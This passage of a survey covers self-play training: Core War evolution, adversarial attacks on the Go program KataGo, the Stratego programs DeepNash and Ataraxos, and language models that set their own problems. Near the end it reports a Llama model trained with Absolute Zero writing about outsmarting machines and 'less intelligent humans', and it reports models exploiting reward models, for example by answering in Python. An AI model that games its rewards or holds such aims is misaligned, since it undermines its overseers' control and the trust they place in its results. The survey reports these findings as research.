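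They reply that the question becomes objective once we specify the observer. To test whether a system is open-ended for people, for instance, we can measure how well people predict what it will do next. We could also ask people to rate novelty and learnability, use a language model as the judge, or train a separate program to make the predictions. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data. No computer can run it exactly, so this is little help in settling an actual disagreement.

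Specifying the observer makes the claim testable, but the result applies only to that observer and that way of scoring. It can support a claim like "this system kept surprising Go professionals for a year", but it can't rule out novelty the observer wasn't looking for.

### Digital Red Queen

POET's obstacle courses could vary in only a few ways. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much less restricted setting, the 1984 programming game Core War. Small programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing one instruction each. The goal is to crash the opponents and be the last warrior running. A warrior might scatter harmful instructions through the memory, copy itself, or search for an enemy before attacking. Warriors can overwrite one another's code and their own, so each warrior's environment consists largely of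 its opponents.

The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The method, from researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly writes and modifies programs, and a simulator tests them. The search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves unusual programs that may lead to better ones later, and the search did significantly worse without it. The round's champion then joins the list of opponents and stays unchanged. In the full method, the next champion has to do well against all its predecessors at once.

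Kumar and colleagues first tried single rounds, evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these programs, 283 (96%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But each warrior had learned to exploit one opponent, and on average it beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs.

The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 human starting programs, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors. One late warrior, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% and beat or tied with 85%. Later rounds favour more general strategies because there are several opponents to face, and a trick that works against only one of them is less useful.

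Some of this improvement may come from more searching, because each round started with the earlier champions. The average also rose when champions faced only their immediate predecessor, but increasing the number of past opponents from one to ten cut the number of three-way cycles by 77%.

Each new opponent also matters less as the list grows. If all opponents influence a candidate's score about equally, the second makes up half of the opposition when it arrives, but the tenth makes up only a tenth. The goal therefore changes less from round to round, and a warrior that does well in one round needs less alteration for the next. Fictitious play slows down for the same reason. If the program keeps only the last three champions, a newcomer always makes up a third of the opposition, so the goal can keep changing.

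Kumar and colleagues found, as they had expected, that the champions' behaviour changed less over time. They were surprised that behaviour also became more similar across the 96 runs, even though each run had started with a different program. They measured behaviour by how well each warrior did against every human opponent. The source code did not become more similar. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently, because selection acts on what a warrior does and not on how its code is written. Warriors that ran many processes at once tended to do best, probably because an opponent has to stop every process to win, and many different programs can use that strategy.

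The convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs. Some of it may have arisen because the warriors came to beat more opponents. If two warriors each beat 80% of the same opponents, at least 60% of those opponents must have lost to both, whereas two that each beat 28% might not have beaten any of the same ones.

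## How close self-play comes to unbeatable play: Go and Stratego since 2022

By 2022 the Go program KataGo had trained by self-play for years and was far stronger than any human. But a program can beat every opponent it has faced and still be far from a Nash equilibrium. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether this was true of KataGo by training an opponent solely to beat it. Their program, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, won almost every game against KataGo but lost to human novices.

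### Training an opponent against KataGo

The attacking program, or adversary, was built much like KataGo, with a neural network and a tree search. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play a program's search uses its own network for this.

The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, switched to later versions as its win rate rose, and then gradually increased KataGo's search. The adversary could also learn from games it lost because, like KataGo, it was trained to predict who would own each point.

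The first adversary exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average and passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost by about 86 points. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

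The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program. The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, this time using 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and got an adversary that used a different method.

### The ring of stones

A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and is captured when the opponent fills the last one. The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, its network usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the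 estimate often changes only one move before the capture.

The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the ring of stones. The word does not refer to a cycle of strategies like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

Using only 600 simulations per move, the adversary did well even when KataGo searched much more than it needed to beat any human.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
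|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary learned during training to set deeper traps. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions where the researchers gave it a billion simulations. Each position was its last chance to win a game it had lost with a million simulations per move.

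People can use the method too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games, without computer help, against the strongest program then available on an online Go server. He also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used rings to beat several other top Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, so people could transfer the idea to other programs better than the adversary could.

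The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on the public server. The results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. Because this cycle links a superhuman program to novices, it is an exception to the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and colleagues proposed. They sampled Go strategies from ordinary search programs, so their samples were unlikely to include an opponent like this one.

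### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move.

The repair worked against that adversary until Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks. It then began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested adversaries against later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table combines results from both papers with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the second paper.

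| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New version with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. Most rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against attacks that use rings.

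Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks by alternating between training KataGo and training the adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and also beat the earlier adversaries. But the next adversary usually found another ring that worked. The last one won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations per move, and had used about a quarter as much computing as the KataGo it attacked.

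The researchers used less than 5% of the defender's computing to train a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096 simulations, and training it further did not help. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 simulations against the unrepaired program, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack but still vulnerable.

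The type of neural network was another possible cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant points. The program reached the level of top human players with enough search, but lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring adversary at 65,536 simulations per move. It also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 simulations per move, although that adversary had trained only against KataGo's convolutional networks.

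Their tests stop at the KataGo network of May 2024, so they don't cover the transformers that the project released in July 2026. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that switching to transformers alone would remove the weakness.

### Why self-play left the gap

Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate. A program may have too little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same strength and judgement.

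KataGo has to lose some of its rings to learn that they are in danger, but in self-play both players use the same network, which rates the rings as safe. Attacking a ring means giving up territory elsewhere for a capture the network doesn't expect, so the search gives those moves few simulations. Neither player punishes the other for this misjudgment, and large rings are rare in normal games anyway. The adversary didn't inherit the misjudgment because it started from random weights and was rewarded for beating KataGo.

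The gift attack has a similar explanation. A commenter on an online copy of *Beyond the Board* points out that the rule against repetition almost never affects the best move. The shape used in the attack comes up in ordinary games, where giving away the two stones is harmless. KataGo's network receives this rule as an input, but its predictions in these positions did not change when the commenter changed the rule.

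Getting stronger at Go did not reliably reduce this kind of weakness. At one stage of training, the original adversary's win rate rose against the latest KataGo while falling against a much earlier, weaker version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker version often survived because it made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do.

### A failure to progress or a blind spot?

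KataGo kept improving against ordinary opponents, so its training did not plateau, cycle or collapse in the usual sense. But it made much less progress when measured by exploitability, since one weak player could still beat it almost every time after all its training.

Exploitability alone may be too harsh a measure here, so Timbers and colleagues proposed also measuring how much training the attacker needed. The original ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and its first retraining against a repaired KataGo took another 1,155. That is a lot of computing for an individual, but little compared with what it took to train KataGo. Once someone has found the attack, a human expert can learn it from game records.

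Training against a specialised opponent can fix a particular version of the attack, which supports calling it a blind spot. AlphaStar's training used exploiters for this purpose. But beginners can learn to avoid the ring trap from a brief explanation, while KataGo still lost to new rings after nine rounds of practice against old ones. It had learned to recognise many examples without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues think enough different attacks might still produce a secure program. Finding those attacks was the bottleneck in their experiment, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

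They also suggest trying training methods that aim for an equilibrium instead of only stronger play. One is DeepNash, which DeepMind developed for Stratego, where ordinary self-play has another problem.

### Why hidden information makes learning go round

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, then tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see the type of an enemy piece only when it fights one of their own. Each side has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em.

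In Go, each position has a best move, and it stays best even if both players know it. In a game with hidden information, a good move can stop working when a player makes it too often. Suppose an attacker sometimes bluffs by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong, and a defender decides how often to challenge. If the attacker bluffs too often, the defender learns to challenge more. Bluffing then stops working, so the attacker bluffs less, the defender has less reason to challenge, and bluffing starts to work again.

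We can write a simple model of this. Let $x$ be how far the attacker's bluffing rate is above its equilibrium value, and $y$ how far the defender's challenging rate is above its own. If both learn in steps of size $\eta$, each step changes them to

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x$$

The distance from equilibrium is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and every step multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With very small steps, the players move in an almost perfect circle around the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.5$, the distance grows by about 12% with each step, so they spiral outwards. They never settle, even though both always adjust in the direction that would have earned them more.

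Fictitious play deals with this by averaging past policies. Another remedy is to damp the movement by pulling each player towards a fixed reference policy. If the reference rates are $r_x$ and $r_y$ above equilibrium and the strength of the pull is $\lambda$, the steps become

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,[\,y+\lambda(x-r_x)\,],\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta\,[\,x-\lambda(y-r_y)\,]$$

Suppose the reference is 0.2 from the equilibrium and $\lambda$ is 0.5. As long as $\eta$ is below 0.8, the players now spiral inwards and settle 0.09 from the equilibrium. They don't reach it because the reference is still pulling them away.

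The players can get closer by using their stopping point as the new reference and starting again. They then stop at 0.04, and at 0.02 if they repeat this. They can also keep the original reference and weaken the pull. With $\lambda=0.1$, they stop at 0.02 without restarting if the step size $\eta$ is below about 0.2, but spiral outwards again if it is larger. DeepNash moves the reference, and the newer Stratego program Ataraxos gradually reduces both the pull and the step size.

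### DeepNash

DeepNash uses regularised Nash dynamics, a self-play method that Zhang and colleagues describe as based on evolutionary theory. It applies the pull by changing the reward. Player $i$'s reward becomes

$$r_i-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi_i(a_i)$ is the probability of the chosen move under the player's current policy, and $\rho_i(a_i)$ is its probability under the reference policy. The subscript $-i$ marks the same quantities for the opponent. A player loses reward for choosing a move more often than the reference policy would, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. If the reference policy bluffs 20% of the time, the current policy bluffs 40% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, each bluff lowers the player's reward by $0.2\times\log 2$, or about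 0.14 on a scale where a win is worth 1.

DeepNash trains with this reward until its policy has roughly settled. That policy becomes the new reference, and training continues. Once the current policy matches the reference, both penalties are zero and the reward comes only from the real game.

The program played without search because the number of possible hidden positions made the usual search methods impractical. DeepMind (2022) described this approach as going "far beyond game tree search altogether".

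In April 2022, DeepNash played on the Stratego website Gravon for two weeks. It won 42 of its 50 matches and ranked third among all Gravon players since 2002, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this made DeepNash the third-best player in the world. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program, or that it would not adapt if they used the same trick twice.

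At the 2023 Stratego world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, so although it was strong, the best humans were still better.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat the best human at a small fraction of DeepNash's cost. Like DeepNash, it learned without human games. One transformer arranges the pieces at the start, and another chooses the moves. The two train together, since the first supplies the second's starting positions, and both learn from the results of the games.

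To damp the learning, the researchers reward the first network for keeping its arrangements varied. They penalise the second, the move network, for straying too far from a policy that picks a random piece and then a random legal move for it. The reward, the penalty and the move network's updates are all large at first, when the program is weak, and the researchers reduce them as it improves.

Reducing the pressures too slowly left the program weak. When they were reduced too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its variety. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. Varied play helps here because it hides information from the opponent and keeps producing new situations to learn from.

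After self-play, the researchers trained a third network to guess the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from everything a player has seen. Before each move, Ataraxos searches in four steps:

1. It uses the guessing network to sample arrangements of the hidden pieces that fit what it has seen.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from those arrangements for up to 40 turns, using its move network for both sides.
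3. It estimates who is winning in the resulting positions and averages the estimates for each move.
4. It raises the probabilities of the moves that did well, without going too far from the move network's original choices, and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

The whole process takes a little over a second on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
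| Training time | 2 to 3 months on 1,024 of Google's processor nodes | 7 days on 16 H100s, then 4 days on 4 for the guessing network |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues made both cost estimates, and the one for DeepNash relies partly on the memory of one of its developers.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks for the series and earned extra money for wins and draws. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Visitors to the world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

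### Where the improvement came from

The paper appeared in November 2025, and press coverage followed in October 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes the network that guesses hidden pieces as the program's "key advantage". The researchers' own tests suggest that the network's contribution was smaller.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
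| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses as if the opponent had moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search free to depart from the move network | 1,733 |

Search added 123 points, enough to score about 67% against the version without it. The guessing network accounts for roughly 70 of those points, though the margins of error are wide. Most of the program's strength therefore came from self-play. Without search, the move network also beat Niemeijer in Barrage, a shorter variant, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

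The last row shows a problem similar to KataGo's. Ataraxos's search uses its own network to predict both sides' moves. Without the limit in step 4, the search picks moves that exploit how that network plays but fail against other opponents, and Ataraxos becomes far weaker than it is with no search.

DeepNash had not reached the limit of self-play in Stratego. Ataraxos, a newer program, became much stronger with about a thirtieth as many games, so the earlier limit must have come from DeepNash's method or how DeepMind carried it out. Better damping was only one of several causes of the improvement. Results got worse when Sokota and colleagues did not reduce the pressures or the size of the updates during training, and also when they trained on every move instead of only those estimated to have made a large difference to the outcome.

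A result from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game that also has hidden information, suggests that self-play may not always need such careful damping. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program with what they describe as plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning or losing. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A copy whose weights were a running average of recent versions consistently played better than the latest version. Averaging would help if the latest version were circling a better policy, but it also smooths out random variation in training.

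### How hard Ataraxos might be to exploit

Niemeijer's 20 games are a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous matches, but a far easier test than the one KataGo failed. A trained adversary can play millions of games and try strategies that no sensible person would consider. Many strong players had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier.

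Ataraxos's training encouraged varied play, which may have exposed some weaknesses that two identical copies would not otherwise have exploited. But the guessing network learned only from the program's own games. Sokota and colleagues expected people might reach positions unlike any in those games, so they randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it generalize. An adversary would look for such positions, and other researchers could train one because the code is public and a full training run costs less than $8,000.

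## Language models that set their own problems, since 2024

KataGo and Ataraxos learned games with long-established rules. Playing by those rules generates every position the program encounters, and the rules determine who wins. Training a language model to get better at mathematics or at following instructions has no such rules, so it requires a source of problems and a way to judge the model's answers.

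Since 2024 researchers have tried having language models set their own training problems, which people did at first. In the most common arrangement, one role (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) answers them, and the problems are supposed to get harder as the solver improves. Papers often describe this as training from "zero data", meaning that nobody supplies problems or answers at this stage, but the model has usually already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

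In SPIN, an early method, a language model trains against its previous version but does not set its own problems (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). The method starts with a fixed collection of instructions and good answers. In each round, the current model writes its own answers to the same instructions. A new version then trains to make the collection's answers more probable and its predecessor's less probable, and becomes the opponent for the next round.

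SPIN was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 examples. After one round it roughly matched direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked, and which had 62,000 new examples. After two rounds SPIN was ahead on most of the tests. The opponent adapts, but the target is a fixed collection of answers, so there is nothing left to learn once the model's answers are indistinguishable from those in the collection.

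### Absolute Zero: Python as the judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the collection. One model plays both roles, and a Python interpreter judges. Every task consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The loop works as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
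2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the task.
3. The solver gets the task with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answer. For the third kind of task, it tests the solver's program on examples that the solver has not seen.
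5. Training updates the model on its results in both roles.

The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. In one later task, the model wrote a program that searches a list for a run of numbers with a given sum, and the solver had to find an input that made the program return 1. After several failed attempts, it tried the list 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The proposer had used a different input, but this one counted as correct because the program returned 1 when run in Python.

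### R-Zero: the majority as the judge

A Python interpreter can't check a mathematics question written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's own answers as the check. It makes two copies of a model, one to set problems and one to solve them, and trains them in turn.

The proposer trains first, while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each of the proposer's questions ten times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when about half the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers matched. The solver trains on these questions and is rewarded for giving the most common answer, and then the cycle repeats.

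R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so nobody has to check it, but that answer can be wrong. If six of ten answers contain the same mistake, R-Zero rewards the solver for repeating it.

### Which problems earn the proposer most

If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could write impossible problems. PAIRED, the level-designing method from 2020, avoided this by training a second learner to show that a level was possible. Absolute Zero and R-Zero instead have one solver try each problem several times. If $p$ is the share of successful attempts, Absolute Zero's proposer earns

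$$r=1-p\ \text{ if } 0<p<1,\qquad r=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and R-Zero's earns

$$r=1-2\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|$$

| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives 50% more reward for setting a problem solved in two of eight attempts than for setting one solved in four of eight. R-Zero gives twice as much reward for the easier problem as for the harder one.

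Huang and colleagues justify their choice with an earlier result that sets a minimum on how much the solver still has to learn from a problem. That minimum is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which also measures the learning signal under Elo and which AlphaStar used to pick evenly matched opponents. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.19 for the harder problem and 0.25 for the easier one. By this measure, R-Zero's reward makes the difference between the two too large, and Absolute Zero's ranks them in the wrong order. But the measure covers only the solver's present state, and hard problems may be worth more later in training.

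R-Zero counts an answer as a success if it agrees with the most common answer. If two of eight answers are right and the other six all give the same wrong number, R-Zero counts six successes out of eight.

R-Zero also penalizes repetition by subtracting from each question's reward the share of the batch that is similar to it. If a quarter of the batch is near-copies of one question, each copy loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the solver's average score in mathematics was 3.3 points lower.

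### What the two loops gained

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models from the Qwen family. In their best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, although it trained on no tasks from a mathematics dataset. Overall gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

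The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. That average weights coding and mathematics equally, and most of the comparison models had trained on only one of the two. In mathematics alone it scored 39.1, below three of the four models trained on mathematics problems, which scored 41.6, 44.3 and 45.8. The one that scored 44.3 had trained on only 8,500 problems, though it started from a model specialised in mathematics.

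R-Zero's experiments include both a direct comparison with Absolute Zero and a version in which the proposer never trains. The figures are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
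| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero did better in each comparison, but it had trained on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero had trained on code. The smaller Qwen model's average score on general reasoning tests also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2.

The column for the untrained proposer is the most useful one for judging adaptive problems, because an untrained proposer keeps writing the same kinds of question however good the solver gets. It accounted for 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained with the larger Qwen model and 2.4 of the 7.4 gained with the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a general 7-billion-parameter model. Training both roles raised its overall score by 7.0 points, and training only the solver raised it by 5.6, though the same model still wrote the problems, so they could change as it learned. Even so, much of the benefit came from practising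 on self-written problems, and rewarding the proposer for well-chosen difficulty often added only a little.

These gains all come from the first stretch of training, since R-Zero's scores fell when its loop ran for longer.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this "uh-oh moment" a safety concern and conclude that systems that set their own tasks still need oversight.

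Other researchers have since applied the loop to new kinds of tasks. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that take varying numbers of steps to answer, and the solver learns to answer them with a search engine.

### Language Self-Play: instructions with no right answer

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer, to judge the answers. One model with 3 billion parameters wrote instructions as the proposer and followed them as the solver. The solver was rewarded with the reward model's score, and the proposer with the negative of the solver's average score.

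Nothing in this proposer's reward discourages impossible requests. If the solver scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proposer would earn −0.25 for a problem solved in two of eight attempts, −0.5 for one solved in four of eight, and 0, the best possible result, for one never solved. After 1,000 rounds, the proposer was asking for a working submarine supplied by a single scuba tank. In some experiments the exchange degenerated into nonsense, and the solver learned to answer most requests in Python because one reward model scored that highly. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added that rating to both roles' rewards.

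Each trained model was scored by how often its answers beat those of the original model, which would beat itself only a third of the time because of ties. The win rate was 40.6% after self-play with the quality rating and 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on a collection of instructions. Applying self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1% but worsened scores on chatbot-style requests from users.

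The 2025 abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* claims that self-play was more effective than training on data, but the scores don't support this, with self-play at 40.6% and training on data at 40.9%. A later version of the abstract drops the claim, adds tests in mathematics and coding, and reports only that self-play can improve a model effectively.

A fixed reward model also becomes easier to exploit as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the proposer and solver, starting from answer pairs with the better answer in each pair already marked.

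### SPIRAL: back to games

Another way to get a reliable judge is to go back to games, as *SPIRAL* did with tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then a move, and it learns only from the final result.

One side of a game may have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game, and subtracts it from the model's reward. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player that wins 70% of games and loses the rest averages 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

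Surprisingly, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 32.4 to 42.9 without training it on any mathematics problems. With two tests of general knowledge and reasoning included, its average rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised this average to 43.4, while a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7.

GPT-4.1 checked the games and mathematics solutions of the model being trained for three habits of reasoning. Late in training, that model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This fits the idea that habits from the games carried over to mathematics, but it doesn't establish that the habits caused the higher scores.

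The starting models may explain part of the gain. The large improvements came from "base" models, which have had little or no training in answering questions. A model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points, and one trained on reasoning gained 1.4. Games may partly teach a base model to use abilities it already has. The results on games are consistent with this. Self-play raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%, averaged over the three training games and three new ones. The instruction-following version, which had not trained on these games, won 57.6%.

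*SPIRAL* also compared self-play with fixed opponents, which is rare in research on language models. A model that trained against random moves got worse. Models that trained against a fixed language model, Mistral or Gemini, improved and then levelled off once they had found strategies that beat it. Self-play gave larger gains on the reasoning tests. This agrees with the backgammon experiments of Pollack and Blair and with Patwa's card players. But each fixed-opponent run used only one opponent, and a varied set would have been harder to exploit and a fairer test.

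### Pretraining from nothing

All the models so far began with human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) asked whether self-play could replace that text. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a tiny language whose instructions move along a tape of numbers, change them, repeat steps, and read or print a number. In principle, this language can express anything a computer can calculate. The learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as bytes.

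The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. That would encourage it to print random bytes, which are always hard and teach nothing. The reward that worked best instead measures whether an output would keep the learner moving the way it has been moving:

$$r=\Big|\big\langle \nabla L(y),\;P\odot(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\big\rangle\Big|$$

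Here $\nabla L(y)$ is the learner's gradient on output $y$, which describes how its error depends on each weight. The current weights are $\theta_{\text{now}}$, and the weights halfway back through training are $\theta_{\text{past}}$. $P$ rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the learner has two weights, $P$ is 1 for both, and $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ is (0.3, 0.1). An output with gradient (2, 0) gets a reward of 0.6. An output with gradient (1, −3) would change the weights more, but it gets no reward because its two terms, 0.3 and −0.3, cancel. Output that the learner already predicts perfectly has almost no gradient, so it gets almost no reward. Random bytes also get little reward, because they push the weights in no consistent direction.

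By round 512, the generator had produced programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random, none printed any of these.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell predictably as they spent more computing power, following

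$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing used, $E$ is the level at which the error would stop falling, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly, so the adaptive choice of programs mattered. A hand-designed source of data, random grammars, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

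The researchers also froze the generator at various stages and trained new learners on the programs it had written up to that point. Programs from longer runs made better training data. This is unusually direct evidence that the generator kept improving, not just the learner.

The results are still very far from those of ordinary pretraining. A 1-million-parameter model trained by self-play needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text, compared with 7.75 for one trained on random programs and 8 for treating all 256 byte values as equally likely. Needing 5.34 bits is like guessing among about 40 equally likely characters. Large models trained on text need less than 1 bit per byte. The largest model in the study had about 24 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

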